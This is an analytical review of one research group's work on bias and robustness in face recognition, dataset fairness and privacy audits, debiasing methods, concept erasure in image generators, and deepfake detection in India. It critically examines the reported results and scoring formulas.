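Nagpal and colleagues call this own-age bias, the age equivalent of own-race bias. The evidence for that label is thin because they trained a separate small network on each age group but tested each one only on its own group. Their results therefore don't show that a network trained on children would recognise children better than adults. Children's faces may be harder for any network to recognise. Jain and colleagues report that matching deteriorates faster with time between photographs when the person is young. Nagpal and colleagues also had few child faces in their data, and one of their two collections had nobody under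 14.

### Attacks and bias as one problem

The group soon began to present bias and attacks as two forms of the same weakness. Singh and colleagues' 2020 overview defines robustness as a face recognition algorithm's ability to handle both intentional and unintentional variation. Masks and adversarial noise are intentional, while changes from medical surgery and differences in ethnicity, age or sex are unintentional.

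The argument assumes that training a network divides the space of possible faces into regions, one for each person, with poorly learned areas near the boundaries. An attacker can search for an image that falls in one of these areas, and an ordinary user's face may fall in one by accident if it differs from most of the training data. The overview therefore calls for a measure of an algorithm's robustness that would also predict biased behaviour.

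This view has some support, since the mask detectors, the adversarial-noise detector and the network trained on one race all did worse on material unlike their training data. But similar failures can have different causes. An attacker looks for the image a network handles worst, while bias is measured as an average over many ordinary images, so a network could treat every group equally and still be easy to fool. Robinson and colleagues found unequal false accept rates that largely disappeared when each group had its own threshold, but separate thresholds would do nothing against adversarial noise. The overview reports no experiment in which making a network harder to attack also made it fairer, or the reverse.

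### From robustness to "trustworthy AI"

By January 2021 the agenda had grown. In *Trustworthy AI*, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2021) outline a conference tutorial on six issues: fairness, explainability, resistance to adversarial attacks, privacy and security, decency, and model attribution, which means crediting the sources of data and models and disclosing how a system was built and tested. They argue that researchers had mostly studied these issues separately and should examine the links between them.

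The tutorial also defines dependable AI as AI that is reliable, verifiable, explainable and secure. The definition omits fairness, so a system could meet it and still work badly for one group. Explainability and security were already among the six issues, but reliability and verifiability are new, and the tutorial proposes no test for either.

The paper proposes a test for decency, the "Decent AI Turing Test". A human evaluator asks a question without knowing whether a decent person or a machine will answer, then judges whether the answer is correct and decent. The machine passes if the evaluator can't reliably tell it from the person, so a machine that was noticeably more courteous than the person would fail. The test also leaves the evaluator to decide what "decent" means, and the paper reports no trial of it. The idea suits chatbots, whose rude replies prompted it, but has little application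 to a program that compares two faces.

The tutorial quotes the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The table compares the tutorial's coverage of these requirements with that of a survey of trust in biometrics that Jain and colleagues published the same year.

| EU requirement | Singh, Vatsa and Ratha | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Quoted, but not one of the six issues | Human review of matches, and an option to give no answer |
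| Technical robustness and safety | Adversarial attacks and security | Poor images, ageing, scale and attacks |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy in building models | Encryption, consent and training without pooling data |
| Transparency | Explainability and model attribution | Explainability |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | Bias and fairness | Demographic bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | A passing citation | Not a separate topic |
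| Accountability | Partly, through model attribution | Mainly as a duty under data-protection law |

The tutorial is stronger on changes researchers can make to a model or its data than on the people and institutions around it. Its most serious omission for face recognition is human oversight. Jain and colleagues describe the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police arrested after a search of 49 million photographs wrongly matched him to a frame of security video. They recommend that human examiners check such matches. This safeguard is limited, since people in the group's own 2014 experiment often wrongly matched disguised faces, but it does make someone responsible for the decision.

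Most of the agenda was common to the field. Jain and colleagues, at Michigan State University, name five conditions for trust in biometrics: robust performance, security, fairness, explainability and privacy. Singh, Vatsa and Ratha added decency and model attribution. The surveys also differ in how they relate the problems to one another. Jain and colleagues assign each problem to a stage of the recognition process, from camera to final match, an approach that works whether or not the problems share a cause.

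### Do distortions hurt some groups more?

Majumdar and colleagues' 2021 experiment is the group's most direct test of a link between robustness and fairness. It examined whether networks that seemed fair on clean photographs stayed fair on distorted ones. The researchers tested LightCNN-29, SENet50, ResNet50 and ArcFace on MORPH, and on a smaller collection, MUCT, for differences between men and women. Each demographic group had 3,000 true pairs and 3,000 false ones. The researchers left one photograph in each pair clean and applied one of six distortions to the other: a covered region, blur, extra brightness, two kinds of noise, or low resolution.

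The table gives a selection of the MORPH results, as GAR at 1% FAR in per cent.

| Distortion | Network | Groups | Clean | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest blur | LightCNN-29 | Men / women | 100.0 / 99.8 | 84.7 / 72.3 |
| Strongest blur | ArcFace | Men / women | 99.9 / 99.7 | 81.1 / 63.5 |
| Face-mask area covered | ArcFace | Men / women | 99.9 / 99.7 | 92.0 / 69.0 |
| Black and white specks | ResNet50 | Men / women | 98.3 / 93.3 | 55.6 / 35.7 |
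| Brightness doubled | ArcFace | White / Black | 100.0 / 99.9 | 43.8 / 85.5 |
| Nose covered | SENet50 | White / Black | 98.5 / 99.3 | 77.2 / 55.4 |

The distortions usually reduced performance more for women than for men. Extra brightness and blur reduced it more for white faces, while covering the nose mostly reduced it more for Black faces. A system that passes a fairness test on good photographs may therefore treat people unequally when the camera is poor or they are wearing masks.

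The evidence is less clear for the paper's claim that distortion *creates* the bias. The clean test, with scores of 100% and 99.8%, was too easy to reveal a difference between men and women. The blur may have exposed an existing weakness, particularly since SENet50 and ResNet50 scored five to six points lower on women even with clean images.

The brightness result may also reflect the distortion more than the networks. The study multiplied every pixel value and capped the results at 255, the maximum. At double brightness, a pixel of 100 becomes 200, but pixels of 150 and 200 both become 255, which erases the difference between them. Light skin reaches that limit sooner. Darkening the photographs might well have favoured white faces instead, but the study only brightened them. Its conclusion that the models are biased against light-skinned people therefore depends heavily on which distortions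 it included.

The paper reports that the other kind of noise, a fine random grain, widened the gap between the sexes very little. For ResNet50, this conclusion is based on the strongest setting, where women did 6.3 points worse than men, compared with 5.0 on clean images. But at the next setting down, the gap was 10.8 points. Gaps can also shrink because a network has begun to fail on everyone. With enough black and white specks, ArcFace verified 3.7% of true pairs for both men and women, which gives it a perfect fairness score.

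None of these distortions was an attack, as the authors note. The experiment supports testing fairness and image quality together, a useful part of the joint agenda. It doesn't show that adversarial attacks affect some groups more than others, or that defending against them would make a system fairer.

### Reducing bias

The group drew on its work on attacks to develop methods for reducing bias. In *Attribute Aware Filter-Drop for Bias Invariant Classification*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2020) train a network to do two tasks at once, such as predicting a person's sex and ethnicity. They identify the filters that are useful for predicting ethnicity, then stop the network from using them to predict sex. This resembles the selective dropout that the group had used to repair distorted images. They report similar performance across ethnic groups on two datasets, even with heavily skewed training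 data.

A later method makes the suppression gradual. Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa (2021), in *Attention Aware Debiasing for Unbiased Model Prediction*, leave a pre-trained network unchanged and add two small modules that score each of its features between 0 and 1. One score, $o_m$, reflects how useful the feature is for the main task, and the other, $o_s$, how much it reveals about the sensitive attribute. The original features *v* then become:

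$$v_m=o_m\otimes(1-o_s)\otimes v$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies the lists number by number. A feature that strongly reveals ethnicity has an $o_s$ close to 1 and almost vanishes.

On MORPH, a model with ordinary training predicted sex correctly for 92.5% of white faces and 94.2% of Black faces. The new method raised these figures to 96.0% and 94.8%. The gap narrowed only from 1.7 points to 1.3, and accuracy was now higher for white faces. The accuracy gap between younger and older people fell more, from 3.4 points to 2.0. The paper reports these gaps as a "degree of bias", the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which for two groups is half the gap. The distortion study uses the same name for a version that gives the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

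Ethnicity is also easier to remove when predicting sex than when recognising individuals, because a person's ethnicity is closely related to how their face looks. Jain and colleagues cite a face recognition method that separated identity from demographic information but lowered overall accuracy. In its 2021 survey, the group lists this trade-off among the open problems and adds that methods designed for one demographic group may not work for others.

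Fairness can also conflict with privacy. Most methods need to know the ethnicity, age or sex of the people in the training data, and the survey notes that privacy rules may forbid collecting or using that information. In *Trustworthy Facial Analysis with Scarce and Biased Data*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Vatsa and Richa Singh, Nagpal (2022) proposes a training penalty called Detox loss, intended to remove the need for these labels. Even if it works, checking that the resulting system is fair still requires knowing which group each test face belongs to.

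## Dataset audits and deepfakes, 2020 to 2026

The experiments on own-race bias had suggested that training photographs were one source of unfairness, and the group later began to audit datasets. *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to score a dataset on fairness, privacy and regulatory compliance. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in August 2024. Four of the seven authors, including Vatsa and Richa Singh, worked at IIT Jodhpur and the other three at Meta.

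### How the audit scores a dataset

The fairness score runs from 0 to 5 and covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age:

$$F=\sum_i r_i v_i+l,\qquad v_i=-\frac{1}{\ln|s_i|}\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of predefined groups that appear in the dataset. There are three groups for sex (male, female and other), six skin tones, nine ethnic groups and ten age bands. The second factor, $v_i$, measures how evenly the photographs are spread over the $|s_i|$ groups present, where $p_{ij}$ is the share belonging to group *j*. A dataset with 750 photographs of men and 250 of women has $r=2/3$ and $v=0.81$, so it scores 0.54 for sex. An even split would score 0.67. The last term, *l*, depends on who supplied the labels. It is 1 if the people pictured described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier labelled them, and 0.33 if somebody judged from the photograph.

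The privacy score starts at 6 and drops by one for each kind of revealing label: names, sensitive attributes such as sex or race, accessories, objects such as credit cards, location, and medical conditions. Compliance is worth up to 3 points, one each for institutional approval, the consent of the people pictured, and a way for them to have their data corrected or removed.

UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 web photographs, shows how the scores combine. It has labels for sex, ethnicity and age but none for skin tone, and its fairness score is 2.71. Those labels cost it one privacy point, leaving 5. It offers a way to remove photographs, which earns 1 for compliance. The authors divide each score by its maximum and take the average:

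$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2.7062}{5}+\frac{5}{6}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=0.569$$

They scored 60 datasets this way, 52 of faces and eight of chest X-rays. UTKFace had the highest fairness score, just over half the maximum. The mean fairness score was 0.96, and about nine in ten datasets scored 2 or less. Compliance averaged 0.58 out of 3. The table gives the three best overall results and some datasets from the group's earlier research.

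| Dataset | Fairness (of 5) | Privacy (of 6) | Compliance (of 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.715 |
| Indian Institute of Science faces | 1.06 | 5 | 2 | 0.571 |
| UTKFace | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.569 |
| MORPH | 2.20 | 3 | 1 | 0.425 |
| Multi-PIE | 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 0.405 |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | 1.50 | 5 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Disguised Faces in the Wild | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.333 |
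| Plastic surgery database | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.278 |

The group ranked two of its own datasets last. Casual Conversations, which ranked first, came from Facebook, now Meta, the employer of three co-authors. Its lead is due to compliance, the easiest part for an outsider to check, and staff and students at IIT Jodhpur ran the experiments.

### What the score leaves out

Disguised Faces in the Wild has a perfect privacy score because the score is based only on a dataset's labels, not on the faces, which are the most identifying part of a face dataset. Many people could recognize the celebrities in this one on sight.

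Researchers need demographic labels to measure fairness, but the labels lower a dataset's privacy score by one point. Mittal and colleagues call this the fairness-privacy paradox and do not resolve it. Because one point is a sixth of the privacy score, labels lower a dataset's average unless its fairness score exceeds 0.83. AAF, a collection of some 13,000 Asian faces, has a fairness score of 0.74, so deleting its labels would raise its average from 0.327 to 0.333 but make bias harder to find.

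Some of the audit's printed scores don't seem to follow from the formula. BFW, Robinson and colleagues' balanced dataset, should score 2/3 for its two sexes and 4/9 for its four ethnic groups, or 1.11 before the label score is added. The audit's printed total is 0.67, so the dataset apparently got no credit for being balanced.

The compliance score measures documentation more than legality. The auditors read each dataset's paper and website and gave zero for anything not mentioned there. They also ranked a classifier's labels above a human observer's because it is more consistent, but a classifier can be consistently wrong about one group. Most importantly, they trained no models, so they didn't show that a dataset with a better score produces a fairer system. They acknowledged that balance is a simplifying assumption and that a group that is harder to recognise may need more photographs.

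The reason for starting with data, Vatsa told the news agency PTI on 17 November 2024, is that it is unrealistic to expect a model to overcome a dataset's problems by itself. The Week ran the story as *Responsible AI Researchers put forth framework to assess datasets 'responsibility' in project* (2024). For a face recognition system in India, Vatsa would prioritise datasets that reflect the country's range of features and skin tones, which western datasets may lack.

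That is sensible advice, but the fairness score conflicts with it. A dataset of only Indian faces covers one of the nine ethnic groups, and since $\ln 1=0$, the evenness formula divides by zero. The score suits a system meant for the whole world, but the list of groups would have to change for a national one.

PTI also interviewed Nitika Bhalla, an AI ethics researcher at De Montfort University who was not involved in the work. She welcomed the attempt but expected the framework to run into difficulty in countries with weak data protection laws, where people don't know how others use or share their data.

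### Reducing bias without sensitive labels

Nagpal's Detox loss was one attempt to reduce bias without sensitive labels. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, make another, for programs that predict traits such as a big nose or grey hair from a photograph. Their method uses other, less sensitive labels as stand-ins for sex and age:

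1. They train an ordinary model for the trait and measure how much its accuracy varies with each of the other labels.
2. They pick the label with the largest gap. They may add a second one that is statistically independent of the first, to improve the chance that one of them is related to sex or age.
3. They split the training photographs into every combination of the trait and the chosen labels, which makes eight groups with two labels. They then train the network to keep each group compact and the groups far apart.

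The main training penalty for the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=\sum_{p\neq q}\frac{V_pV_q}{\|M_p-M_q\|^2}$$

where $M_p$ is the average feature vector of group *p* and $V_p$ is its spread. The penalty falls as the groups tighten or move apart. A smaller second penalty discourages filters from duplicating one another.

The authors give full counts for one trait, bangs (a fringe), on 6,880 test photographs. The table turns those counts into percentages.

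| Training | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Bangs missed, men | Bangs missed, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9 | 75.1 | 100 | 100 |
| New method, two labels | 91.6 | 91.6 | 33.3 | 20.4 |

The accuracy gap is gone, but the model still misses a third of the men with bangs, compared with a fifth of the women with bangs. The ordinary model answered "no bangs" every time, and it looked biased only because bangs were more common among the women.

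Majumdar and colleagues introduce a fairness measure, Overall Performance Equality, to expose models like that one. However, their formula reduces to the difference in error rate between two groups, which is the ordinary accuracy gap. A model that always answered "no" would still get a perfect score if the trait were equally common in both groups.

The same problem probably affects their results on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. For neckties, the new method cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 18.0 points to 8.4, slightly better than a version that used sex labels in training (8.6). But the ordinary model and an older debiasing method had identical scores, to two decimal places, on all three CelebA traits in the detailed results, most likely because both always answered "no". If so, much of the improvement would come from having a model that doesn't give every photograph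 the same answer.

The results for big noses, on a different dataset, are more convincing because the ordinary model did not have this problem. With one stand-in label, the gap between men and women fell from 2.7 points to 1.1, and overall accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.8%. With sex labels, the gap was 0.7 points. Choosing the stand-in labels at random gave worse results, so the selection step helps.

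The privacy benefit depends on which labels stand in for sex. The label chosen for sideburns had a correlation of 0.79 with sex, which makes it close to a sex label itself. For grey hair the correlation was only 0.11, yet the gap still fell from 5.9 points to 3.4, almost as far as with sex labels. Such a weak correlation can hardly explain that drop, which may instead come from better training of the network.

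### Erasing a concept from a trained model

The audit gives a dataset credit for deleting someone's photographs on request, but a model already trained on them may retain what it learned. Removing this learned information is called unlearning, and Mittal and colleagues describe the available techniques as far from perfect. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) addresses a side effect of unlearning in image generators. A model altered to no longer generate golden retrievers may also get worse at generating other retrievers.

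Their method, FADE, first uses the generator to make images of many concepts. An image encoder turns the images into feature vectors, and FADE selects the concepts whose average vectors are closest to the target concept's as its neighbours. It then trains a small add-on to the network with three penalties. One pushes the target away from its old representation, another moves it towards an empty prompt, and the third keeps the model's output for the neighbours unchanged.

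The paper reports at least 12% better retention than earlier methods, in tests that included dog breeds, flowers and birds. The method is useful for removing a kind of content, but it does not satisfy a person's right to erasure. The tests covered categories rather than individuals, and stopping a generator from drawing something does not prove that no trace of the training photographs remains.

Erasing a concept from an image or video generator can also leave traces. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents TRACER, which identifies the erased concepts in seconds and works against a range of unlearning methods. If an erased concept were a person, TRACER could reveal who had asked to be removed.

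### From one kind of deepfake to many

Generators also produce convincing images of things that never happened. In 2018, the group had a detector for faces made by generative adversarial networks, an early type of image generator. It next worked on detecting the output of Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's expressions to another person's face in a video.

Kumar, Vatsa and Singh (2020), in *Detecting Face2Face Facial Reenactment in Videos*, noticed that a network trained on whole faces relied mainly on the nose and mouth and missed errors elsewhere. They therefore used five copies of a standard network, ResNet-18. One looks at the whole face and each of the others at one quarter of it, and a final layer combines their verdicts. The training penalty is

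$$L=L_{\text{face}}+\sum_{n=1}^{4}L_{\text{quarter }n}+\lambda L_{\text{combined}}$$

With the last term alone, the system relied too heavily on the whole-face network. The other terms force the network for each quarter of the face to learn to spot fakes by itself. Weighting all the terms equally ($\lambda=1$) worked best.

The researchers used 1,004 YouTube videos and their altered versions, keeping 150 of the originals for testing. They sampled ten frames from each video and tested three levels of compression, because social media platforms compress uploads. The table shows the percentage of frames classified correctly.

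| Training frames | Tested uncompressed | Tested with light compression | Tested with heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99.96 | 58.26 | 52.66 |
| Light compression | 99.56 | 99.10 | 55.43 |
| Heavy compression | 96.73 | 95.76 | 91.20 |

A detector that was nearly perfect on clean video did little better than the 50% expected from guessing once the video had been compressed. Training on heavily compressed frames largely solved this problem. At that compression level, the best competing method reached 87.8% and a single ResNet-18 reached 88.2%. The 91.2% result appears to come from a better-than-average run, since the paper also gives a mean of 90.4%, presumably for heavy compression, but that mean would still be higher than both. Every fake came from Face2Face, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects fakes from other generators.

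To test that, the group built larger datasets. In *DeePhyNet*, Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied deepfake phylogeny, which means tracing the sequence of programs that altered a video. Thakral, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) used 28 generators to make the broadest collection, *ILLUSION*. Its roughly 1.4 million samples include face swaps, cloned voices, and wholly synthetic pictures, videos and music. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three existing detectors. The last column covers 24 deepfake videos from social media and 21,000 images from the commercial generators Midjourney and ArtGuru.

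| Detector | Trained on | Face swaps | Wholly synthetic | Commercial and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-FWA | Face swaps | 98.4 | 42.8 | 21.4 |
| DSP-FWA | Wholly synthetic | 49.8 | 99.3 | 72.7 |
| DSP-FWA | Both | 97.2 | 99.2 | 86.3 |
| F3Net | Face swaps | 85.1 | 46.8 | 34.1 |
| F3Net | Wholly synthetic | 49.8 | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| F3Net | Both | 88.1 | 95.6 | 70.3 |
| Xception | Face swaps | 85.1 | 49.7 | 63.3 |
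| Xception | Wholly synthetic | 50.2 | 97.7 | 72.5 |
| Xception | Both | 88.1 | 97.2 | 65.0 |

Detectors trained on wholly synthetic media detected less than 2% of the face swaps. Their accuracy was near 50% only because they classified almost everything as real. The same networks were good at identifying which generator had produced a fake, and DSP-FWA did so correctly for 98.7% of face swaps. Each generator leaves its own traces, so a detector that learns those traces has little to detect when the generator changes.

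However, the drop combines the effect of a new generator with that of different subject matter. The face swaps show people talking, while much of the synthetic material shows objects and scenery. Training a detector to find badly blended faces does not prepare it to recognise artificial landscapes. Open-set testing with a new face-swapping program would probably produce a smaller drop.

The last column also needs care because its test set contains no real images. A detector that called everything fake would score 100%, and one older detector reached 99% largely that way. Thakral and colleagues present the set as close to the deepfakes of mass misinformation campaigns, but nearly all of it is ordinary text-to-image output. More varied training did not reliably help, since adding face swaps to the synthetic material improved DSP-FWA's results but lowered the scores of F3Net and Xception. All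 the generators date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests do not include forgers who know the detector, a threat Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned about.

### Fakes in other languages

ILLUSION also has a test set from social media in 26 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Gujarati. The researchers scored four audio detectors by equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. After training on both of ILLUSION's main sets, the detectors had error rates of 2.5% to 6.9% on cloned voices of the kind they had trained on, but 51% to 58%, no better than chance, on the multilingual recordings.

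Detectors that judge picture and sound together also failed. MRDF, which did best on familiar clips, recognised 87% of those in which both picture and sound were fake, but only 9% on a set of 225 multilingual clips.

Language is only one possible cause. The new recordings came from unknown generators, and their sound quality, as measured in the paper, was far worse than that of the training material. Isolating the effect of language would require fakes in several languages, made with the same generator and at the same recording quality.

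Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh (2025), in *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM*, provide better data for such a test, with 4.2 million audio samples in English and 17 Indian languages. Their detector combines features from two speech models, one that captures what the speaker says and one that captures how it sounds, and passes them to a language model. The detector was 94.2% accurate when moved from English to Japanese on one existing dataset, and 84.5% accurate when moved from English to Chinese on another. A detector can therefore still work after a change of language, although misclassifying nearly one recording in six is too many errors for automatic decisions.

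### Saakshya and public policy

In October 2025 the Indian government selected Saakshya, a deepfake project from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, for support under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. It was one of five projects chosen from more than 400 proposals, according to the government's press office (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The list gives institutions as the applicants, so it does not show whether Vatsa or Richa Singh leads the project.

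Saakshya's full title describes a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework" for detection and governance. In a multi-agent system, several AI programs divide up a task. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. ETV Bharat reported that IIT Jodhpur "will" spearhead the work, which describes a plan, not a tested system. The government was still citing Saakshya in July 2026, but that doesn't show how well it works. ILLUSION suggests that a convincing trial would need generators absent from the training data, compressed video and recordings in many Indian languages.

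In June 2026, India issued an advisory on synthetic faces in identity checks. An attacker can feed such a face directly into the system as a digital image, and NIST's 2023 test of spoof detectors did not cover this kind of attack.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, acknowledges Vatsa's input in its paper on responsible AI, but the acknowledgement alone does not show which recommendations Vatsa influenced or supports.
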